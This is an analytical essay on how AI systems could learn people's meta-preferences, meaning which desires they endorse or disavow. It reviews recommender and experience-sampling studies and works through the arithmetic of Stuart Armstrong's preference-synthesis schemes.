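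People clicked less on the articles they ideally wanted and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. The commercial benefits were smaller. People said they would pay an extra 35 cents a month, a 19% increase, but nobody had to pay it, and almost half the people in a pilot study had said they would pay nothing.

The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn ideals from some people and predict them in others well enough to make a difference. It is weaker evidence that acting on ideals improves people's lives. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the actual recommender a paternity scandal. Someone who thinks finance tips are worthier reading has the same reason to say so beforehand as to say two minutes later that they did her good. Participants did say they enjoyed them less, however, so they weren't simply praising whatever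 sounded respectable.

The temptations were also mild. Khambatta and colleagues compared their two recommenders on the training participants for whom they would have made different picks. The ideal recommender's pick scored about 15 points higher than the other pick on ideal ratings, but only about 4 points lower on actual ratings. Most of these people were giving up very little that they wanted, far less than the smoker would be.

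### The respectable answer

People asked about their ideals may report the ones that others approve of. The woman who loves jokes might say that she would ideally watch documentaries, because that is what a serious person would say, and still refuse a pill that would remove her love of comedy. A system trained on her answer would recommend documentaries instead of comedy.

The training study may show signs of this. Khambatta and colleagues compared their personalised predictions with recommending the same top-rated article to everyone. Personalisation raised the average actual rating of the recommended article from 52.5 to 59.1, but raised the average ideal rating only from 65.1 to 68.3. The smaller gain in ideal ratings could mean either that people's ideals really are more alike than their wants, or that people agree on what the respectable answer is.

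Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to get around the problem by asking people to design a news feed for an imaginary person instead of describing their own ideals. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. Participants rated the resulting feeds as more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and the feeds drew on more reliable sources.

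Designing a feed for someone else removes one reason to show off, but participants are then answering a different question. Many people would put more foreign news in a stranger's feed than in their own. Participants also adjusted the feeds to the imaginary person's relationships and circumstances. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants were judging what is appropriate for people to see in a shared space, which is fairly close to the social approval the method was supposed to filter out. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so we can't tell from the study how common such gaps are.

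### Everyday temptations

Psychologists also limit flattering self-descriptions by asking people about particular desires within minutes of their arising. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) had 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg carry a device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour. They said how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

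Participants reported 7,827 desires. About 47% conflicted with another goal at least mildly, and 9% conflicted highly. People tried to resist 42% of their desires, and trying seemed to help, since they acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and 70% of those they didn't. The strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with other goals, so an AI system probably can't use strength to identify unwelcome desires.

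*What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) broke the same data down by type of desire. Conflict seems a poor sign of disavowal, because the desires that conflicted most with people's goals were for leisure and sleep, which most people probably don't disavow. Spending, sport, media use and tobacco came next, and thirst came last. People were worst at resisting media use, giving in 42% of the time when they tried to resist. *Too Depleted to Turn In*, a later study of bedtime procrastination, found a similar pattern of resistance. Participants tried to resist 62% of their desires for sleep and 54% of their desires for sex, but only about 6% of their desires for soft drinks and other non-alcoholic drinks.

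People can resist a desire without wanting to be rid of it. Hardly anyone who fights off a nap in a meeting would choose never to want sleep again. Hofmann and colleagues define conflict as perceiving some reason not to act on a desire, and often the reason is just bad timing. Participants named 7,573 conflicting goals. About 57% concerned achievement or the use of time, such as finishing an essay. Only about 5% concerned ending a dependence, staying abstinent or moral integrity, the goals most likely to involve objecting to the desire itself. Some people who cited their health or their time may also have wanted to lose the desire, but the researchers didn't ask them about this.

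Conflict can also depend on timing. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four similar datasets covering 559 people. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire did not act on conflicting desires significantly less than others, but they acted on harmless ones more. The pattern was weaker, and not statistically significant, in the two datasets the researchers had not already explored. If the pattern holds, people with good self-control are often choosing when to enjoy something, and a system would serve them poorly if it assumed that someone who resisted a desire on Tuesday would also want to resist it on Saturday.

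Many self-control conflicts involve no temptation. In *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, participants reported a conflict on 34% of 41,461 occasions. They had trouble starting something on 17.6% of all occasions, trouble keeping going on 9.2%, and trouble holding back on 7.1%. Studying was the activity they most often struggled to start. In Ashton and Franklin's table, people who struggle to start or keep going would be closer to the person who dislikes exercise than to the person with a guilty pleasure. A system that looked only for unwelcome cravings would miss most of the reported conflicts.

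Whether people try to resist a desire also depends on their company and personality. In *Everyday Temptations*, people tried to resist 38% of their desires when nobody around them was indulging, but only 28% when somebody was. A system that treated resistance as disavowal might infer that a smoker disavows cigarettes at his desk but endorses them at parties where others are smoking. Perfectionists resisted more than other people, and people with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict, perhaps because they saw less reason to deny themselves what they wanted.

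Experience-sampling researchers still tend to ask much the same questions. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* asked participants whether they had a desire, whether it conflicted with another goal, and whether they resisted it or acted on it. Participants could answer all of these questions without revealing whether they would rather not have the desire. Adding one question to each prompt, perhaps whether they would take a pill to remove the desire, would produce the data that a value learner needs.

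### Commitments and regrets

A designer might look for people who use commitment devices, which make it harder or more expensive to act on a desire later. Examples include an app that blocks video sites and a deposit that a friend keeps if a smoker lights up. Using such a device is better evidence that a person wants to be held back than saying so. But, like the hidden biscuit tin, it doesn't show whether the person objects to the desire itself.

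The absence of a commitment device shows even less. People only set one up if they foresee a lapse and can manage the effort, and some people arrange their lives so that they don't need one. In *Everyday Temptations*, people with high self-control scores reported fewer conflicts and less resistance, and independent raters judged their desires to be slightly less problematic. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that such people steer clear of temptation in advance. Wenzel and colleagues caution that these people may instead have good habits, or care less about pleasure. If Hofmann and colleagues are right, the people who deal best with their unwanted desires would leave the fewest signs of having them.

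People feel regret after the event, when they know how things turned out. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a measure of regret. At the end of some period, the system estimates how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, and counts the dissatisfaction as high if she can see a readily available alternative she would have preferred. Designers set the maximum dissatisfaction they will tolerate.

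The result depends on when the period ends. The smoker may be content as he puts out a cigarette, sorry when he coughs the next morning, and very sorry at sixty. Choosing any of these moments is a normative assumption. If the system has changed him in the meantime, his later approval may not mean much, as with the pill that makes people love titanium cubes.

Regret is also usually about an act and its consequences. A woman who chips a tooth on a biscuit will regret eating it, whether or not she minds liking biscuits. People also regret restraint as well as indulgence. Wenzel and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes allow themselves a treat because they expect to regret missing it. A system that counted only regrets about giving in would make people seem more austere than they are.

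### A conversation about respect

A more demanding method is to help people think before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that interviews a person about a value and turns the conversation into a reward function for that person alone. The system was tested mainly on respect. Participants watched a blue agent collect apples on a small grid, from its own orchard and sometimes from its neighbours', and judged whether the agent was behaving respectfully.

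The interview has several steps:

1. The system sorts a large pool of recorded behaviour into clusters and shows the person a typical example from each. The person says whether the agent is being respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, the model guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It then asks whether picking up litter or stealing apples should matter too.
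3. The person accepts or rejects these suggestions, and can go back and reassess the first examples.
4. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks about that one. If p is the probability it gives to "respectful" and q the probability it gives to "disrespectful", its uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|. An example with p = 0.55 and q = 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about it before one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which has an uncertainty of 0.2.

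The finished reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. It gives a new piece of behaviour a reward of 1 if it assigns "respectful" a higher probability than the other label, and 0 otherwise.

After the interview, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers compared these labels with the outputs of the reward model and several baselines. One baseline was a similar language model that was given the person's explanations of examples but had no reflective dialogue. The others were small neural networks trained on up to 30 labelled examples per person, with either one network for each person or one for everyone. A second study replaced the orchards with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

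| Method | Respect (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Simple network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| Simple network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue added 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). It needed only four examples per person for respect and six for the dilemmas. People disagreed so much about respect that a single model for everyone was useless. They agreed more about the dilemmas, where the networks did better than the dialogue once the networks had enough examples. The language model was GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, and a current one would probably make better use of the same conversations.

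The dialogue may also have changed the answers it was meant to discover. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, and Blair and colleagues report that the suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions. They see this as a benefit, since people often have no settled view of a new situation and have to construct one. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. If the system suggested that litter mattered and the person then started to care about litter, the system would predict the new labels well partly because it had helped to produce them. Collecting labels before the dialogue, or a week later, would show how much of the gain came from this.

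Nobody in these studies was judging their own desires. In a similar interview about the woman's sugar craving, the interviewer might first guess that she objects to the distraction, then ask whether she has considered her teeth, her weight or the example she sets her children. She might end up disavowing the craving much more firmly than before. Questions about her grandmother's baking could instead weaken her disavowal. Armstrong's proposal would rely on brief hypothetical questions, which leave less room for this kind of steering.

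### Reasons instead of rankings

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that asking people to endorse or reject preferences is the wrong starting point. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they object that a ranking of options records what someone would choose but not why. Someone might rank a career above friends out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the ranking would be the same. The researchers think meta-preferences are an improvement but don't solve the problem, because designers have to bring in outside ideas about what is good for people when they decide which preferences to discount. Matija Franklin, who co-wrote the earlier papers on meta-preferences, also co-wrote this one.

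One proposal is to represent a value as an "attentional policy", meaning the things a person looks for when making a choice that matters to them. A consideration counts as a value only if the person cares about it for its own sake. If someone looks for a high salary only to feel secure, the value recorded would be security.

One way to ask people which desires they endorse is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned considerations such as whether the girl would have a chance to talk to mentors with more life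 experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. The method combines these judgements into a graph, which a system can use to find the values that people consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is impressive for a question about abortion. But the figure only measures whether people accept the result, so it doesn't show whether the interviewer recorded what people already cared about before the interview.

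Reasons are more useful than a score to someone deciding whether to keep a desire. If the woman says she watches comedies for the moments when her whole family laughs at once, a system learns something about which comedies to suggest and why a pill would be a loss. If she says she eats biscuits only to get through the afternoon, the method would treat the biscuits as a means to something else, and a system might offer her a walk instead.

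However, this could discount her desire for biscuits whether or not she disavows it. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and responsibility from other signals, such as tastes, fads and addictions. The woman who happily eats one ice cream a week may have no reason beyond liking ice cream. She endorses the taste anyway, and a method that counts only deeper reasons could easily miss that. Some people probably like jokes in the same way.

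Edelman and colleagues also warn that after a person has talked with an AI system for a long time, it becomes hard to tell which preferences the person would have reported unprompted and which they merely accepted when the system suggested them. They direct this warning at methods that store values as loose text, but it seems to apply to their own interviews too, since a language model conducts them. Restricting the format of the answers may keep out political slogans, but a leading question can produce a false answer in any format.

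### Feeds that keep asking

People's ideals change, and they forget what they have told a system. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a study of AI assistants, therefore recommends asking people twice, once when the assistant responds and again after they have seen the results. It also reports that users sometimes reconstruct their preferences, so a person's two answers may differ because they have learned something or because the first question made them think more about what they want.

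Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested repeatedly asking people about their preferences on a real video feed, using *Compass*, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users list what they want to see more of and what they want to avoid, and the extension asks short follow-up questions as they scroll. For instance, if someone watches several video game clips and then clicks "dislike" on one, it offers to add games to the list of things to avoid. It then inserts and removes videos directly, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm learns the user's stated preferences instead of their habitual ones. A user who asks to avoid games has in effect set up a commitment device and explained what it is for.

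In a ten-day trial, 15 people used either Compass or a version that left them to update their preferences and adjust the feed themselves. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where people tended to forget that the system was there. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 20% of the others. Compass users also spent 59% of their viewing time on such videos, compared with 21% for the other group.

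The trial was tiny, but it suggests that a single questionnaire would be a poor basis for a system that people use every day. The 49% needs some care, though, because Compass counts a video as wanted if it fits the user's stated preferences, and Compass suggested some of those preferences based on what the user had watched. If someone accepts "traditional craftsmen" as a suggested interest after she watched three videos about basket-weaving, her feed will count as better aligned from then on, whether or not she cared about baskets before. A system that asks every day also has many more chances to influence the answers than one that asks once.

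## Using meta-preferences to reweight desires

Suppose a system has learned that the woman with two tastes craves sugar but wishes she didn't, and that she loves jokes and is glad she does. It still has to combine these desires and her preferences about them into one reward function. Stuart Armstrong, a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the most detailed procedure for doing this. He worked out the arithmetic in 2018 and a broader research agenda in June 2019, and the two versions can treat her craving quite differently.

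In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong deliberately aims for a synthesis of a person's values that is serviceable rather than beautiful. He says earlier attempts either ignore most of what people value, as theories that count only pleasure do, or analyse a tiny part of it, as the many papers on trolley problems do. To be "adequate", a synthesis must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and any strong preference or meta-preference must strongly influence the result unless the person's other preferences firmly oppose it.

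The 2019 version covers one person at roughly one moment and does not try to make anyone better. A bigot's preferences would produce a bigoted reward function, unless the bigotry rested on a factual mistake or the bigot had meta-preferences against it. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, their reward function would include "being happy" and "being respected". If that expectation were wrong, the system would steer them toward something else.

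### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what people want, so Armstrong looks for preferences in people's thoughts. His basic unit is the partial preference, in which a person imagines two situations that differ in only one respect and labels one of them as better. Wishing to be rich instead of poor is a partial preference, and so is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. *Simple and composite partial preferences* adds examples such as preferring one painting to another or not liking to be punched.

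Meta-preferences fit the same definition. The woman pictures herself getting through an afternoon without thinking about biscuits, compares that with her usual afternoons, and labels the first as better. The only difference is that the mental model is about her own wants.

This avoids the impossibility result because two people who behave identically can have different models in their heads. But as Armstrong acknowledges, it adds the normative assumption that these labelled models are what a person really wants. No fact about the world requires anyone to accept that assumption.

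Armstrong's definition also excludes reflexes from a person's values but includes the person's attitudes to those reflexes. Most people instinctively fear fire and would not want to lose that fear, but someone who is afraid of flying may well want to lose theirs. Amusement park rides are a harder case, because people don't want to be too frightened to get on, but they don't want the ride to feel perfectly safe and bland either. A system should weaken that fear but stop well short of removing it, which it could not do if its only options were to keep or discard the fear.

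To use a partial preference, the system has to know what the parts of the mental model refer to. Armstrong proposes working this out empirically. If some pattern in the woman's brain reliably predicts whether there are biscuits nearby, the pattern can be taken to stand for biscuits. It might really stand for "sweet thing in a tin", but in her ordinary life the two nearly always go together, so the difference rarely matters. But an observer free to pick very complicated patterns could find one that correlates with almost anything.

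The system must also decide which models in her brain represent her own judgements. When she imagines her mother disapproving of the biscuits, her brain contains a model of her mother, including her mother's labels of better and worse. A system that mistook these labels for her own would wrongly record her as disavowing her desire for the biscuits. To avoid this, it would need a theory of how brains distinguish one's own judgements from imagined ones, and cognitive science was far from providing one when Armstrong wrote.

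Armstrong concedes that reading mental models directly is closer to science fiction than to a method. In practice, a system would have to rely on evidence such as what people say. He thinks the definition would still help the system judge when to distrust that evidence. If the woman tells a dinner party that she never eats sugar, her statement is misleading evidence because it doesn't match her mental model. A system that understood this could be wary of other situations in which people have reasons to misreport what they think, without a programmer having to list them all.

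### Questions that nobody has to ask

People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. A woman catching a train is probably not thinking about jokes or sugar. Armstrong therefore defines a person's preferences to include the judgements she would make if briefly prompted. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, the prompt can be any short event, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on a background television. She would only need to form a mental model and judge something within it, even if she said nothing.

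The system has to estimate what she would think in response to each question rather than ask her, because there are far too many questions and asking them would change her. This is a bit like the news recommender that predicted what people would ideally read without asking them. Each hypothetical question has to be the first one in the period under consideration, which might be a week, so that no earlier question could have pushed her towards an answer.

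Even brief questions can be leading. Someone might say yes to "Would you like to stop being pestered by thoughts of biscuits?" and no to "Would you like to stop looking forward to biscuits?", though both describe much the same change. Armstrong expects such contradictions, particularly on subjects people have never thought about. He treats the pattern of contradictory answers as information that the synthesis has to deal with.

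He also distinguishes simple preferences from composite ones. A question about whether to save a sacred relic or a human life may prompt a single comparison, such as that no life is worth sacrificing for a mere object. Or it may prompt a long chain of reasoning about history, worshippers and the value of life, in which case the answer combines several preferences. The system would ideally learn these preferences separately, because they may apply differently in other situations.

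Some meta-preferences could readmit desires produced by long persuasion. For example, someone might say she would want to like something if she heard a convincing argument for liking it. Armstrong accepts such conditional preferences only if a short stream of information could satisfy the condition. He would also give more weight to those that fit a consistent story about who the person is or wants to be.

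Finally, he reduces the weight of preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world of conscious plants, because people's concepts may not work properly there. The procedure does this even though the person may feel quite certain. This could be a problem for the woman with two tastes, because a pill that painlessly removes a sense of humour is rather strange to imagine, and the system might therefore discount her refusal of it. It would do better to use more ordinary evidence, such as how she feels about having laughed all evening.

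### From fragments to weights

Each partial preference has a weight that represents its intensity relative to the others. Before a system can add the preferences together, it has to extend each one beyond the two situations the person imagined.

It does this by grouping similar preferences and extending each group. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. That dislike could be used to rank any two possible worlds in that one respect, though it would not cover everything else the person cares about. Meta-preferences can help form the groups. For instance, if someone strongly wishes to be free of bias, her own idea of bias might help sort her other preferences.

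Armstrong at first thought that standard machine learning could do this. That seems plausible for muggings but not for a preference such as wanting there to be more happy experiences, because nobody knows how to tell which physical systems have experiences. He agreed that machine learning could not do that yet, and said that the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to. The problem is no easier at that step, but many everyday tastes probably don't depend on solving it.

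Armstrong's original definition of the basic unit needed some repair. *Toy model piece #1* points out that it could not capture even a simple thought like "the more people smile, the better the world is", which ranks a whole series of worlds.

The next problem is units. Suppose the woman's taste for sugar is measured in grams per week and her taste for comedy in hours per week, and both have a weight of 40. If she could eat 0 to 700 grams of sugar but watch only 0 to 20 hours of comedy, sugar can contribute up to 40 × 700 = 28,000 to the total, and comedy only 40 × 20 = 800. Sugar therefore dominates because of the units chosen, rather than because she prefers it.

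To correct for this, Armstrong usually divides each preference by the difference between the best and worst the person could do by its standards. Both tastes then range over a single unit, and each contributes at most 40. But the result depends on her circumstances. If she lived somewhere with only two hours of comedy a week, each hour would be worth 40/2 = 20 instead of 40/20 = 2, though her sense of humour would be the same. Armstrong admits this method has no especially nice properties, but doesn't think the alternatives do either. Another option is to look for mental models in which she compares the two tastes directly, such as when she decides whether to give up dessert for a theatre ticket.

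Once the preferences are in comparable units, the system adds them together. Armstrong thinks contradictions between preferences are less of a problem than they seem, because compromises are usually available. For example, an altruist with violent urges could do charity work and play aggressive online games, and the sum would favour this over a life that satisfied only one of the two preferences. But such compromises partly satisfy every desire, including those a person disavows and does not want satisfied.

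### Raising and lowering the weights

In the 2019 agenda, the system first combines the person's meta-preferences with one another, just as it combines ordinary preferences. It then uses the result to increase or decrease the weights of lower-level preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic response, summarises the procedure as sorting preferences into levels and working down from the top.

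For the woman with two tastes, the system would start with her wish to lose the craving, her gladness about jokes and perhaps her faint feeling that she ought to be more serious. It would use these to give less weight to her desire for sugar and more to her taste for jokes before deciding what to do for her. This procedure requires each meta-preference to refer only to preferences at lower levels. Preferences that refer to themselves, or to one another in a circle, need separate treatment.

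Although the method works down from the highest-level meta-preferences, a weak meta-preference need not override a strong desire, as in the later preference-change paper. Armstrong gives the examples of a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour, set against a strong love for a particular person or a feeling of empathy for an enemy. In each case the meta-preference slightly lowers the weight of the feeling but does not eliminate it.

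*Learning (meta-)preferences* describes an earlier, simpler model without this protection. In that model, a desire counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some higher level, and higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. A wish to stop procrastinating would therefore override the urge to procrastinate, however strong the urge. Only a still higher preference could limit that wish, such as a third-order preference for keeping one's imagination, if having ideas requires some daydreaming. The post acknowledges that weighing the levels against each other might be better, but says that it isn't clear how to do this.

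Weighing preferences by intensity protects people from their own passing ideals, but it also protects strong cravings. That seems backwards for Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose craving is a problem because it is so strong. The scheme can help him only if its measure of intensity also gives a high weight to his wish to be free, which it would not do if the weights came from his behaviour, since he keeps giving in to the craving.

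### Preferences about who one is

Armstrong separates preferences about the world from identity preferences, which are about what sort of person one is. For example, wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world, which an astronomer could satisfy for everyone.

Identity preferences seem more fragile to Armstrong, and he suggests combining them differently. When preferences are added together, a large gain in one can make up for the near-total loss of another. Suppose one possible future satisfies a person's two identity preferences to degrees 9 and 1, while another satisfies them to degrees 5 and 4. A sum favours the first future, by 10 to 9. Scoring each future by its less satisfied preference favours the second, by 4 to 1. Armstrong proposes a smoothed version of this second rule, which would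 make it hard to trade away any part of who someone is.

This might protect the woman's love of jokes better than any weight could. If finding things funny is part of her identity, a system could not easily replace it with more of some other pleasure.

People often express meta-preferences as wishes about identity. A woman who craves sugar might say, "I want to be someone who doesn't spend her afternoons thinking about biscuits." If the system treats this as a meta-preference, it lowers the weight of her craving, so the craving is no longer much of a reason to bring her sugar. If the system treats it as an identity preference, becoming such a person is a goal in its own right, and the system has a reason to change her. This is roughly the difference between disapproving of a desire and wanting to lose it, which Ashton and Franklin illustrated with mushrooms. Armstrong thinks a person's own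 exchange rates should ultimately decide how her preferences combine, but the system would still have to work out which kind of preference she meant.

### The arithmetic of 2018

The 2019 agenda explains the order in which to do things but does not give a formula for how far a meta-preference should move a weight. The 2018 post does. It describes each of a person's values, v, with two kinds of number:

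- The weight w(v) measures how strongly she holds the value, from 0 to 100. A value she has no opinion about has a weight of 0.
- The endorsement θ(v, x) measures how far the value approves or disapproves of something else, x, from −1 to 1. Here x can be a reward, such as the pleasure of sugar, or another value.

A value's influence on x is its weight multiplied by its endorsement. "I like eating bacon", with a weight of 50 and an endorsement of 1 for the bacon reward, adds 50 to the weight of that reward. A meta-preference with a weight of 60 and an endorsement of −0.5 for some desire subtracts 30 from that desire's weight. Using two numbers makes it possible to represent someone who cares a great deal about her meta-preference but wants only to weaken the desire, like the person who wants roller coasters to be a little less frightening.

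The formalism distinguishes disavowing a reward from wanting its opposite. Armstrong's example is body weight. One person wants to be thin, another wants to be fat, and a third doesn't want to care about her weight. The second person positively endorses the reverse of the thinness reward. The third negatively endorses both the thinness reward and its reverse, because she wants neither to count.

Without some further rule, the system could not tell these people apart. If disavowal subtracted from a reward without limit, enough of it would make the reward negative, and the system would start making a woman gain weight when she only wanted to stop thinking about her figure. Armstrong therefore stops the subtraction at zero, so that disavowal can at most cancel a reward.

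The same distinction applies to sugar. Suppose the woman's craving gives the sugar reward a weight of 40:

| Her other attitude, at weight 60 | Resulting weight on sugar | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather the sugar reward didn't count | 0, because 40 − 60 stops at zero | Neither seeks nor avoids sugar for her |
| Wants to go without sugar | 40 − 60 = −20 | Keeps sugar away from her |

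A person who disavows her craving for sweets may still enjoy a slice of cake at a wedding, and a system that took it away would have inferred her preferences incorrectly.

When a meta-preference is about another value instead of a reward, Armstrong's 2018 scheme needs a rule for which to deal with first. He averages over every possible order of the person's values. For each order, he goes through the values in turn, adjusting each one's weight by the endorsements of the values before it and never letting a weight fall below zero. The method always produces an answer, even when values refer to one another in circles. The averaging has a large effect on what happens to a disavowed desire, although Armstrong tells readers who don't care for the mathematics to skip it because it contains "no real insight".

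### A craving under two rules

The following figures are calculated from the published rules, and Armstrong does not report them. Suppose the woman's craving for sugar has a weight of 40, and her meta-preference against it has a weight of 30 and an endorsement of −1. The calculation for the 2019 scheme uses the subtraction and the floor at zero from the 2018 scheme, but applies the meta-preference first.

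If the meta-preference comes first, it subtracts 30 from the craving's weight of 40 and leaves 10. If the craving comes first, the meta-preference is applied too late to affect it, and all 40 remains. The averaging scheme takes the mean of the results from these two possible orders, which is (10 + 40)/2 = 25.

Now suppose she hates the craving, and the meta-preference has a weight of 60. Applying the meta-preference first reduces the craving to 0. The averaging scheme gives (0 + 40)/2 = 20.

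| Weight of the meta-preference | Craving left if the meta-preference goes first | Craving left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 25 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

Averaging can never reduce the craving below 20, because the craving comes first in half of the orders. So a single opposing meta-preference never removes a desire under the averaging scheme, however much the person wants to be rid of it. This fits poorly with Armstrong's own requirement that a strong meta-preference should strongly influence the result, though halving a desire is some influence.

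Averaging over orders also weakens endorsements of a desire. Suppose a woman's love of jokes has a weight of 40, her gladness about it 30, and her faint wish to be more serious 5. If both meta-preferences are applied first, her love of jokes ends up at 40 + 30 − 5 = 65. Averaged over the six possible orders of the three values, it ends up at 52.5. Each meta-preference comes before the love of jokes in half the orders, so on average it has half its effect, unless the floor at zero changes the result.

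Both rules rank jokes above sugar, as she would wish, so either would do if the only question were which of her tastes to favour. But they differ in whether she gets rid of her craving for sugar.

More disavowals would bring the averaging scheme closer to removing the craving. With two meta-preferences against it, each strong enough to cancel it alone, the craving survives only when it comes before both. That happens in a third of the orders, so the average is 40/3, or about 13. With nine such meta-preferences, it would be 4. But the scheme uses all the statements that a person might agree to, so "I wish I didn't crave sugar" and "I'd be happier without my sweet tooth" could count as two meta-preferences or one, and the count changes how much of her craving remains. Grouping similar preferences before combining them, as Armstrong proposed in 2019, should reduce this problem, but somebody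 still has to decide how similar preferences must be to belong in the same group.

The result also depends on whether her wish is worded as disapproving of her liking for sugar, which is one of her values, or of the sugar reward. The scheme allows both, and the figures above assume the first. If the wish disapproves of the reward directly, the order makes no difference. The system subtracts the wish's weight, leaving 10 when the weight is 30 and nothing when it is 60. So the 2018 scheme can remove a desire after all if the disavowal enters the calculation in this second form, though few people who say "I wish I didn't crave sugar" could say which form they had in mind.

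### What a leftover weight can do

Armstrong is reluctant to discard any preference completely and would rather keep it in a much weaker form, which he argues will make little difference to most decisions. He also thinks that most of the disasters people imagine from AI involve goals that are too simple, and that nobody has a clear test for telling good simplicity from bad. Discarding a preference that belongs could be a serious loss, while keeping a few that don't would be slightly inefficient.

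This is a sensible precaution against errors by the system. If it has mistaken her mother's disapproval for her own, she will be glad that it didn't delete her craving for sweets. But a weak preference has little effect only when a stronger one opposes it. Suppose the system is choosing her afternoon snack, and the only relevant preferences are her craving, which favours a biscuit, and a mild concern for her health, which favours an apple and has a weight of 15. Her meta-preference against the craving has a weight of 30.

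| Rule | Craving | Health | Snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the meta-preference | 40 | 15 | Biscuit |
| Apply the meta-preference first | 10 | 15 | Apple |
| Average over the orders | 25 | 15 | Biscuit |

Under the averaging scheme, she gets a biscuit, just as she would from a system that ignored meta-preferences. She would still get one if the weight of her wish to be free of the craving rose to 60 or 100. Without the health concern, perhaps because the biscuits were harmless, even a craving with a weight of 10 would get her one. If someone objects to the craving itself, and not only to its effects, her objection would then change the craving's weight but not what the system does.

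Leftover weights also carry a technical risk. Suppose a reward function adds up a thousand weak preferences, each meant to range from 0 to 1, but a mistake lets one reach a million in some bizarre situation. A powerful system would pursue that situation and neglect the other 999 preferences. Armstrong agreed with this objection and thought a smoothed minimum would be safer than a sum. He still thought it was a bad idea to throw preferences away, because he considered keeping them necessary, though not sufficient, for a good result.

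### Preferences about the procedure

People may also have views on how a system should combine their preferences. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences to count for more. The woman with two tastes might say that when she has thought something over, the system should follow her conclusion and ignore what she feels at four in the afternoon.

The 2018 post allows for this by letting people's values include endorsements of whole procedures. Each procedure produces a reward function, and reward functions can be added, so the system can run several procedures and combine their results in proportion to how strongly the person endorses each. If she endorsed both rules above equally, her craving would end up at 17.5, halfway between 10 and 25.

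Armstrong acknowledges that this doesn't give her complete control, because the original procedure still calculates how much her views on procedures count. He also doubts that many people have such views, and suspects that those who do are mostly trying to favor a particular desire. For example, a smoker who argues that simple, immediate pleasures deserve more weight may well be trying to favor the desire to smoke.

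In 2019 he narrowed what such preferences could do. A person can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, because that is an instruction about how to combine preferences, but can't ask for the final reward function to be simple, because that is a demand about the outcome. The system combines the highest-level instructions in the standard way, uses the result to decide how to combine the level below, and continues downwards. Demands about the outcome go in a separate category, which designers might use as a final check that the reward function doesn't have terrible consequences.

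So the woman could tell the system to give priority to her considered judgements, and in principle it would. But it would first weigh that instruction by the standard method, and people who have never thought about this would get the defaults.

### What got built, and what came next

In June 2019, Armstrong gave the whole approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and thought it 95% likely that some of the ideas would be useful elsewhere. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large ones in the concept. He noted, however, that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same of their plan to make major progress on AI in one summer.

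The implementation gaps appear to remain open. Armstrong planned a toy model that would go through every step with an algorithm standing in for the person, and posted a full version that October. Such a model can show whether the steps fit together, but not whether they match people's verdicts, because the simulated person has only the preferences its maker gave it. Nobody seems to have run the full procedure on a human being, which would mean estimating her answers to many one-step hypotheticals, putting numbers on her endorsements, and comparing the resulting weights with what she says she wants to keep. That comparison matters most for predicting which desires people disavow, and it wouldn't require brain scans. A researcher could ask a few hundred people how strongly they hold a desire and how strongly they disapprove of it, apply both rules, and see which better predicts what they would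 do with a pill.

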